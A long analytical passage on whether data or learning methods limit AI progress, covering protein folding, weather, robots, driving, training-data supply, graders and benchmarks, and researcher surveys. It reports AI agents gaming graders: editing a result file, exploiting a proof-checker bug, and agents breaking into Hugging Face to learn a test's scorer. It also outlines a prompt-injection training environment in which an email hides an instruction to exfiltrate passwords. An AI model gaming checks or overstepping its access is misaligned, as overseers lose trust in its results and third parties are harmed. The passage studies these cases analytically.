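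A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 under the name OpenFold and retrained it on small parts of the archive. With about 10,000 protein chains, under a tenth of the usual number, it did almost as well early in training as with all of them. With only 1,000, it was roughly as accurate as the first AlphaFold, which led the 2018 contest after training on the whole archive. So a better method could reach that accuracy without most of the recorded structures. However, the retrained systems still used the full sequence databases, and the designers had the whole archive available when they developed the method.

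The sequences show a similar pattern. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, but that having more than about 100 improved it little. A lack of data therefore limited accuracy for proteins with few relatives, while biologists had already collected enough data on the rest before anyone knew how to use it.

CASP helped too. Its organisers had tested predictions on unseen proteins every two years since 1994, so everyone could tell whether a new method was better. Laboratories had already borne the high cost of finding each protein's structure, so programmers could check their predictions cheaply.

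### Cells

Researchers have tried to repeat this success with models meant to predict how a living cell responds to a change. In a typical experiment, they switch a gene on or off and measure the activity of thousands of other genes. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared how well seven deep-learning models, including five pretrained on data from millions of cells, predict the results of such experiments.

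One of the datasets came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models had to predict the results for pairs they had not seen. The comparison method simply added the separate effects of the two genes. If raising gene A increases the activity of some third gene by 2 units and raising gene B increases it by 1, the prediction for both is 3. None of the deep-learning models beat this method, even though it cannot predict interactions between genes, which are the main reason for studying pairs. When the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was not altered in the training data, none consistently beat a simple linear formula or even the average response.

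Pretraining on other experiments with altered genes improved the linear formula more than pretraining on unaltered cells, which hardly helped. The example of the protein and the illness would lead us to expect this. The result therefore favours the version of the data view in which more experiments are needed.

Two responses have complicated that result. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that the usual error measures were at fault. Most genes barely react to a given change, so a model that always predicts the average scores well without learning anything about the change. Using measures designed to avoid this, they found that deep models did beat uninformative baselines. If they are right, the models' apparent failure was partly due to poor measurement. The other response was to collect more data. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a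 model trained on more than 100 million experimentally disturbed cells and about 170 million undisturbed ones. Arc reported that State beat the simple baselines, but it had changed the model's design as well as the amount of data, so its report does not show which mattered more.

### Weather

Researchers have separated the effects of better observations and better models most directly in weather forecasting. A forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists make by combining new measurements with the previous forecast, a process called data assimilation. A model then calculates how that state will develop. Better instruments, better models and better assimilation all improve the estimate.

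In 2013, Linus Magnusson and Erland Källén examined thirty years of improvement in forecasts at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared the centre's real forecasts with a second series, which researchers had made by applying one fixed model and assimilation method to the observations from every year since 1979. Only the observations changed in the second series, so any improvement in it came from new instruments. The real forecasts improved much more, and Magnusson and Källén attributed most of the gain to better models and assimilation. But a fixed system cannot make full use of instruments it wasn't designed for, so some of the gain attributed to better methods came from combining them with new satellites.

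AI then improved forecasts without any new instruments. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of the weather between 1979 and 2017. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues reported that it was more accurate than the European centre's leading forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The centre has run its own AI model alongside the conventional one since February 2025. These systems found relations that physical modellers had missed for decades or lacked the computing power to calculate. They also depend on physical modelling, because meteorologists used a physical model and assimilation to produce both the training data and the starting point for each forecast.

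Better measurements can extend weather forecasts, but the gains are limited because small errors in the starting estimate grow roughly exponentially. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds only two days of useful forecast, and adding another two days requires halving it again. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested how much of the error in GraphCast, an AI weather model, comes from its starting estimate. They kept the model fixed and used the weather that actually occurred to search for the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. This reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average. When they gave the same starting states to a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21%. Apparently, most of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own faults, and only part of it had corrected the estimate of the atmosphere. Without the second test,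 it would have been easy to attribute the model's faults to a shortage of data.

Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen and colleagues described in 2025, produces forecasts directly from measurements. Using about a tenth of the usual observations, it beat the main American forecasting system on several variables. But its training targets came from the same reconstruction that GraphCast used, so it had learned indirectly from the rest of the observations.

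### Robots

Meteorologists have decades of atmospheric records, but hardly anyone has recorded the hand movements needed for tasks such as folding a shirt. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated the shortage of robot training data at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read the text used to train leading language models. He doubts that simulation, online video or people steering robots by remote control can fill the gap soon. Simulators reproduce flight and walking well but handle the friction and bending of everyday objects poorly, and eight hours of steering a robot produces only eight hours of data. He proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now, so that they can collect data as they work.

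The time needed to close the gap depends on how fast data is collected. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record Goldberg's total of 100,000 years in a decade. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of data on robots and people handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Its 270,000 hours equal about 31 years, or 0.03% of Goldberg's total, and collecting the rest at that rate would take about 1,700 years.

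A more basic objection is that robots may not need as much data as a language model. Fanqi Lin and colleagues used more than 40,000 demonstrations to train robots to imitate people on a few tasks, then tested them in new places with new objects. Success rose with the number of different places and objects in the training data, but further demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people moving from place to place collected enough data for about 90% success on two simple tasks. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reported in 2025 that a robot trained in about 100 homes did nearly as well in a new home as one that had trained there. The variety of places and objects therefore seems to matter more than total hours, which makes Goldberg's 100,000 years a poor measure of what robots lack.

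This is still evidence for the data view, since progress came from new kinds of recordings. Generalist AI also reported that its models improved predictably as it added data, though the company was evaluating its own models on its own tasks. None of these results shows that better learning methods would help less than more data. These tasks are also much easier to cover with data than everything a person can do with their hands.

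### Driving

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. By September 2025 those cars had traveled about 127 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 5 million hours, or 250,000 times the teenager's practice.

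The ratio overstates the difference in learning. Most of those miles were paid trips rather than training, although Waymo could also learn from them, and it ran billions of miles in simulation. The teenager has spent sixteen years watching moving objects and guessing what other people will do. Teenagers are also not very good drivers, and in the United States those aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Even so, a company that could train a car to drive as well as a teenager in 20 hours would have solved a problem that collecting more data has not solved.

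Checking is a separate burden, and no improvement in learning removes it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out its size in 2016. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car had exactly that rate *p*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be *e*^(−*pn*). For a deathless record to be convincing, this chance must be below 5%, so *pn* must be about 3 and

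*n* = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A perfect driver would need to cover the same distance before its record alone proved it at least as safe as people. Engineers can reach a conclusion sooner by counting minor crashes, which are much more common, but then they must assume that fatal crashes decline along with minor ones.

Transformer reports an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that self-driving followed much the same path of self-play as AlphaZero, which mastered chess in about four hours. Self-driving has taken decades because safety limits how fast each round of practice can go. Slow feedback greatly delays a system that needs millions of attempts, but it would delay a learner as efficient as a person far less. A teenager who needs twenty hours of practice to learn to drive would finish in less than a month, even at an hour a day.

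### The enzyme dispute

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system found a pattern or was given it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this kind of analysis.

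Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their work, but had regularly used Claude and shared key findings with it. Mestre fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and notes that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme itself was already known.

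If Claude worked independently, it found a pattern in under a day that took specialists much longer to find and understand. But it may only have recalled Mestre's findings if his drafts had reached its training data. Outsiders could test this by repeating the search with a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre first shared his findings, though a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

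The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre says his group analysed the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. On either account, somebody found the pattern in existing records. The evidence was available for years before anyone published an explanation, which supports the view that pattern-finding was the limit at that step. But nobody has established what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and more searching of the same databases is unlikely to settle that without laboratory experiments.

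### Other reasons for the differences

The broad ranking of fields matches what the data view predicts fairly well. AI has progressed fastest in mathematics and code, and more slowly in cell biology and household robotics. But fields were not randomly assigned their data and feedback, and they differ in other ways that could also explain the ranking.

Companies invest where they expect returns and where their staff can judge the results. AI developers are programmers, so they notice bad code at once, have colleagues who can write training problems, and can sell the finished product to firms like their own. Few of them could judge a nurse's work. Some of AI's lead in coding over other fields may come from the extra attention coding gets, and a field that looks promising attracts more attention.

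Text also represents some kinds of work much better than others, as in Reed's contrast between programmers and diplomats. A model trained on text would therefore do better at programming than at carpentry even if the two were equally easy to check. Mathematics also benefits from the precise abstractions that Belova and colleagues stressed. 72news.ru reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created.

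The biggest problem with the comparison is that easy checking helps with both data and pattern-finding. During training, it produces data because a company can keep the attempts that pass. It also improves pattern-finding without new data, by letting a system in use try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones. Researchers cannot tell from the speed of progress in mathematics which effect was larger. They could separate the two by training two copies of a model, one with a proof checker and one without, and then testing each copy both with and without a checker.

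Comparisons within a field avoid some of these problems. Contestants in protein prediction all had the same archive, and one method was far ahead. GraphCast beat existing forecasters by learning from records they already had. In both cases, a better learning method made better use of a large stock of good data. The cell models had plenty of data, but it was the wrong kind, and robots did better in new homes when people recorded more homes. These cases suggest that the bottleneck depends more on what a field has already collected than on whether its experiments are expensive. Protein crystallography was slow and costly for fifty years, but biologists had already done most of the measuring AlphaFold needed by the time it arrived.

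## Industry records: training data, graders and tests

Language models, like AlphaFold, benefited from data that already existed. People had been putting text on the web for decades before anyone trained a large model on it, and AI companies copied much of it at almost no cost. Whether data limits further progress depends partly on how much of this text is still unused, what else companies can train on, and how reliably they can tell whether training has worked.

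### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text people have written and when AI companies would have used all of it. They started with the number of pages in Google's index, which researchers can infer from how many results Google reports for common words.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1,200 billion |
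| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
| Raw stock | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share worth training on | Not stated | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repeating the text | Not stated | 3 to 5 times |
| Usable stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

Multiplying the central figures for pages, bytes and tokens gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure of 510 trillion is higher, apparently because the ranges are lopsided. The usable share is small because so much of the web is junk. In one experiment, a model did best when its trainers threw away 90% of the crawled text. The estimate of the gain from repetition comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. Villalobos and colleagues capped it at 5 because companies rarely make more than four passes over the data.

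They then estimated demand. The largest training sets of 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, 10 trillion becomes 400 trillion in a little over four years. A second projection started from computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla results call for about 20 tokens per parameter, so a company with *C* operations to spend wants

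D = √(20C/6)

tokens. For 5 × 10²⁸ operations, that is again about 400 trillion. Combining the two projections gave a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Many companies train smaller models on more text than this formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the date would be 2027, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study, and with a hundred times as many it would have been 2025.

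The amount of available text is very uncertain, but it has little effect on when the text will run out, because demand more than doubles every year. Ten times as much text would last only 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using social media posts and private messages would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but say it would gravely violate people's privacy. Hiring writers would hardly help either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

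By the same arithmetic, a learning method that got five times as much from each token would postpone the shortage by less than two years if demand kept growing at the same rate. But the usable stock depends on how well trainers can filter and repeat text, as well as on what is on the web. The first version of the study, in 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026. PBS's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data* (2024) reports that the date moved partly because developers had learned to make better use of existing text.

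### Whether the text has run out

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that by 2026 some leading researchers were saying the good text had already run out, which they call "peak data". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts the date slightly later, projecting that companies could exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027.

Both claims could be right. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the Common Crawl archive holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of those are worth using, the archive has 13 to 52 trillion good tokens. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions, so a company that relied on the archive might have used nearly all of its good text while the wider web still held several times as much. The archive also grows slowly. According to *Rethinking AI data*, it held over 250 billion pages in 2024 and over 300 billion in early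 2026, while the earlier trend in training sets implies nearly sixfold growth in demand over two years.

Nobody outside the companies can check how much training data they have used. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training set sizes of several of their largest models. The forecast for 2028 extends a trend in published figures, but the companies have stopped publishing the most important ones.

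Pictures and video might extend the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that all the images and video on the web are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, and judged that too little to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI later suggested that such material might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, enough to last until about 2030. The estimates differ because nobody knows how many words of text a second of video can replace. Most frames add almost no new information. Epoch AI acknowledges that models still handle images less well than text, and that companies would keep buying video only if it improved valuable abilities.

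### Text written by models

AI companies can easily produce enough text to replace what they have used. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is comparable to all the good text in Common Crawl. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in May 2024 that the company had experimented with "generating lots of synthetic data" for training, according to a report carried by The Star and PBS.

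Models trained on other models' output can lose detail. Suppose one word in a thousand is "quince", and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that "quince" is missing from the sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the model never writes the word, so a second model trained only on the first one's output cannot learn it either. With each new model, more rare words disappear and the text becomes more uniform. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar decline in real language models and called it model collapse. Keeping human text in the training data prevents the worst of it, because a later model can learn a word that an earlier one missed.

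Even when collapse is prevented, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times as fast, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Models trained only on synthetic text do well when they are small or have a narrow task. On this evidence, synthetic text has mostly saved computation. Kim and colleagues got a better model by adding generated text, but they started with only 200 million real tokens, far fewer than any leading company has.

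*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a newer approach in which a generator rewrites existing human-written documents. Its developers reward it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text that helps the particular model being trained. They report continued gains from the same documents. This is another way to get more from fixed evidence, since the generator is not supposed to add facts of its own.

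Companies get much more out of synthetic data when they can check it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of practice for its R1 model. A grader discarded the failures, and each verdict gave the model information that its own output did not contain. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which a model spends a long time improving its answers, and the next model learns to produce answers of that quality straight away. AlphaZero improved at chess in much the same way.

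How well this works depends on the grader's accuracy and how hard the problems are. Suppose a grader accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Wrong attempts the grader accepts | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |

The grader in the last row is as accurate as the one in the first, but half of what it accepts is wrong because the model so rarely succeeds. So a company that moves to harder problems needs a more accurate grader to keep its training data equally clean.

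Another possible limit, according to Epoch AI, is that a language model generates data from what it has already learned, which may not include some important abilities. Expert demonstrations can teach the model abilities it lacks, and tools or simulators can produce results it could not have predicted.

### Building a training environment

Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. A simple one might work like this:

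1. An engineer sets up an imitation office with an inbox and a file of passwords, and gives the model an ordinary job, such as summarising the day's emails.
2. A red teamer, an expert in attacking such systems, writes an email containing a hidden instruction to send the passwords to an outside address.
3. The engineer writes the grader. It gives 1 point if the summary covers the important emails and no password leaves the office, and 0 otherwise.
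4. The engineer runs a current model in the environment many times and reads the records, looking for unclear instructions and for ways to score without doing the job.
5. During training, the model makes 16 attempts. If 4 of them succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the failures less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it.

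Step 3 is easy to get wrong. For example, a grader that checked only the passwords would give full marks to a model that ignored every email. A program can inspect the outgoing mail, but a person or another model has to judge the summary.

Step 5 helps explain why companies need experts. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So the attack has to fool the current model sometimes but not always, and as models improve, fewer people can write one that does. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He said many other fields have the same shortage, and that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre knows the work firsthand, but he also sells environments and so benefits if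 customers think good ones are scarce.

Reed cites an account by another supplier, Mechanize, in which one engineer spends about a week building an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers would build about 50,000 environments a year. How much those would cover depends on how well models apply what they learn in one environment to other tasks. If training a model to ignore instructions hidden in emails also taught it to ignore those hidden in calendars, web pages and spreadsheets, a few thousand environments might cover most office work. Reed argues that if this kind of transfer were strong, companies would have demonstrated it by now. The lack of demonstrations is weak evidence, because companies publish little about their training.

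Recording experts at work would be quicker, but McIntyre thinks the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods, even though a human apprentice learns a good deal by watching. The shortage of environments is therefore partly due to the limited learning ability of current methods. More experts would relieve it, and so would a method that could learn from the recordings.

Reed doubts that recording would be quick even then. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering an AI system's questions. He told Transformer that collecting enough data to begin would take months, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use such data. He expects delays like these to add several years. Forethought assumes that somebody has already found a much better learning algorithm, so its plan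 needs only four months of recordings.

Reed also guesses that, if the internet had never existed, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $30 an hour, even ten billion hours would cost $300 billion, so no company could buy that much for one field after another. The guess depends on the assumption that future models will need as many examples as today's do, which Forethought disputes.

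### What companies spend on data

AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, compared with tens of billions for computation. The companies also generate data themselves, and Transformer reports guesses that this takes about 20% of their computation.

These figures are too rough for a proper estimate, but an example shows what they might imply. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on outside data and $20 billion on computation, a fifth of which goes to generating data. It then spends $6 billion on data in total and $16 billion on other computation. If it divides its budget well, a one percent increase in data would help a little over a third as much as a one percent increase in other computation. Data would then be an important input but not the main limit.

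Heavy spending on data shows that it is worth buying, but not that it is what limits progress. Spending can rise while the supply of data stays the same, for example if companies bid against each other for the same few red teamers. Outsiders know some of what companies spend and can see the finished models, but companies keep most of their training results secret, so outsiders do not know how much each dollar improved a model.

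### When the grader is wrong

A test is an instrument for measuring AI systems and, like a telescope or a balance, it has both random and systematic error. On a test of 500 problems, a score of 80% has a random error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model means little. Faulty problems cause systematic error, which adding more problems of the same kind does not reduce. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) concludes that the ability to measure AI is advancing more slowly than AI itself.

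A faulty grader used in training changes the model, unlike a faulty test, which misleads the people who read the score. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. Five of the 99 honest attempts succeed. In the other attempt, the model edits the file that records the result, and the grader accepts the attempt. If the company then trains the model to imitate these six successes, about 17% of its next attempts will use the trick. Because the trick works every time, it spreads faster than skill, and it will account for half of the successes in the second round even if honest attempts now succeed 20% of the time.

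A grader that rejects good work also harms training. If the tests for a bug fix require a function name that isn't in the instructions, training discourages correct fixes that use another name.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the screened version of the software-repair test. These problems made up 27.6% of the whole set, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full test, so a programmer who made only correct repairs might score no more than about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 had already come close to that, with 81%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it stopped treating the test as a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the test "Flawed" in September.

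These faults make scores too low, while the lenient grading that Reed criticised makes them too high. The two errors do not simply cancel out, because a model that has memorised the expected repairs can pass the unfair problems and so may outscore a model that programs better but has not memorised them.

Errors like those that Epoch corrected in FrontierMath are easy to miss while models score 5%, because wrong answers are expected. They become obvious once a model that is often right disagrees with the answer key. By then, the test may be nearly unable to distinguish better models. The corrected top level has 43 problems, each worth 2.3 percentage points, so a score of 97.6% leaves only one problem on which a better model could do better.

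### Tasks that take people days

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tries to avoid such ceilings by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

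In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". Few of the tasks are long enough to test such a model. If a model solves almost every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the longest task, and curves that fit the results about equally well can put it at 30 hours or at 300. Like the scaling laws, the measurement is much less reliable outside the range of the data.

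Cheating makes horizons harder to measure. In June METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. Anthropic estimated that month that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest figures, a factor of about 24, equals about a year and a half of progress.

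Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but at great cost. If METR wanted 100 tasks of 100 hours each and had three people do each one, the work would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years for one person working full-time. METR could hire many people at once, but each would still need two or three weeks per task, and METR would have to keep the tasks secret so that no company trained on them. A model could outgrow the new set within months. Better measurement of long projects therefore does need more data.

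### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty "the evaluation problem". To keep improving a system beyond human level, developers need frequent scores that reflect general ability, stay accurate on tasks no person can do, and are hard to cheat. They also need to produce new tests as fast as the systems improve. Nobody knows how to do all this at once. Genewein and colleagues expect that a shortage of training data might only slow progress, but warn that self-improvement could stall without good enough feedback.

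Large groups of AI agents have looked for weaknesses in their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. In a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the method soon spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it.

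Genewein and colleagues suggest two approaches to testing. Developers could automate test-making, for instance by having systems compete against each other or having one system set problems for another. Such tests get harder as the systems improve, so developers need not run out of them, but a system can be good at a particular contest without being generally intelligent. Alternatively, developers could judge systems by open-ended results such as scientific progress, which are much harder to fake.

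Open-ended results come slowly, however. Suppose one system makes two important discoveries a year on average and a better one makes three. Because discoveries arrive irregularly, the expected difference would take about twenty years to reach twice its random error. Running twenty independent copies of each system would provide the same evidence in one year, if there were enough problems and laboratories for them all. Even a year is very slow for a company that wants to compare hundreds of training methods.

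### Better scores and better abilities

Reed bases his main prediction on this difficulty. He expects that if AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre, they will choose the changes that raise scores on the tests available there, and the scores will rise much faster than the ability to do anything outside. An automated researcher could easily tell whether a new model writes faster code, but not whether the model has become better at choosing the drone design that would help Ukraine most. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

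Simple statistics support part of this. Suppose researchers try 1,000 changes to a model and keep the one with the highest score. If the true gains vary as much as the test's errors, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's apparent gain is real on average. If the errors vary three times as much as the true gains, a tenth of it is. Ability still improves in both cases, so a poor test tends to slow progress rather than stop it. A fault that stays in the test over many rounds does more harm, because each new model can exploit it further.

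The main reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person might have to try dividing by 23 primes to find the two that multiply to 8,051, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. As Transformer explains, this is why companies can train models on checked answers in mathematics. Where checking is this easy, the grader can be less capable than the system it grades, so training can continue past human level.

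Many valuable tasks lack this advantage. Checking that a program is free of security holes can be harder than writing it, and no one can be sure that a company's ten-year plan works until the ten years have passed. Epoch AI suggests that existing models may be able to judge work that no program can check. The disagreement between automatic graders and software maintainers is a reason for caution, since models might learn to get higher scores from a model judge without doing better work.

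AI companies could test Reed's prediction directly by letting automated researchers improve a model against a fixed set of tests, then giving customers the old and new versions without saying which is which. If Reed is right, the new version would score much higher on the tests, but customers would find it only slightly better.

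## Surveys and forecasts: what each view implies for timelines

No company has published such a test, so people who want to know what limits progress often ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed them several times and asked about this directly.

### What researchers think drove progress

AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 738 replied. Each received a random selection of questions. Some had to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have improved over the past decade if there had been less of one input.

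| Imagined change over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much effort on the size and availability of training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

Data and algorithms tie, but the data question is about halving the effort people put into datasets, while the algorithms question is about halving the progress itself, with "conceptual insights being half as frequent". Half the effort usually produces more than half the result, because people tend to do the most useful work first. The tie therefore means that respondents who took the wording literally rated data slightly above algorithms.

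The answers are also surprisingly large. If the gains from hardware, data and algorithms were additive, halving all three would halve progress, so the three separate losses would sum to about 50%. The medians sum to 160%. Respondents might give answers like these if they thought of the three as perfect complements in balanced supply, because halving any one would then halve the output. They might also give them if they anchored on the word "half" and wrote down 50%.

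Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Respondents again thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They therefore ranked data as more important than algorithms. But individual answers varied widely, and far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. The question also concerned the past decade, when companies had a great deal of unused text.

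Other surveys cover whether current methods are enough to produce AGI. A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of them thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods would be enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The two surveys differ too much in sample and wording to show that opinion changed.

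People who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't always expect it to take long. In the Cybernews poll, 22% said that AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% must have thought both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

Neither poll asked what the breakthrough would be. It could be a better learning algorithm or a cheap robot that collects data on physical work. Someone who doubts that scaling will succeed may expect models to generalise badly or companies to run out of text. These majorities therefore support the pattern-finding view less strongly than they first appear to.

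### The dates researchers give

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. This is a more demanding standard than AGI, since a system could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks without being cheaper or able to do physical work such as plastering a wall. A separate group of respondents estimates when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

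| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the last two columns should be close together, yet in the latest round they are 56 years apart. Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for each of three probabilities put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of three dates put it 34 years away. The published date combines the two. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean also changes the result a lot, while the type of curve hardly matters.

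The sample is another weakness. Only 10% of the people contacted in 2024 responded, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

A few of the 2023 forecasts can already be compared with events. Respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems within 27. Three years later, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, researchers most often chose one in computing or mathematics. They were too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics, but that is little reason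 to make every other forecast earlier by the same amount, because few fields have answers that are as easy to check.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

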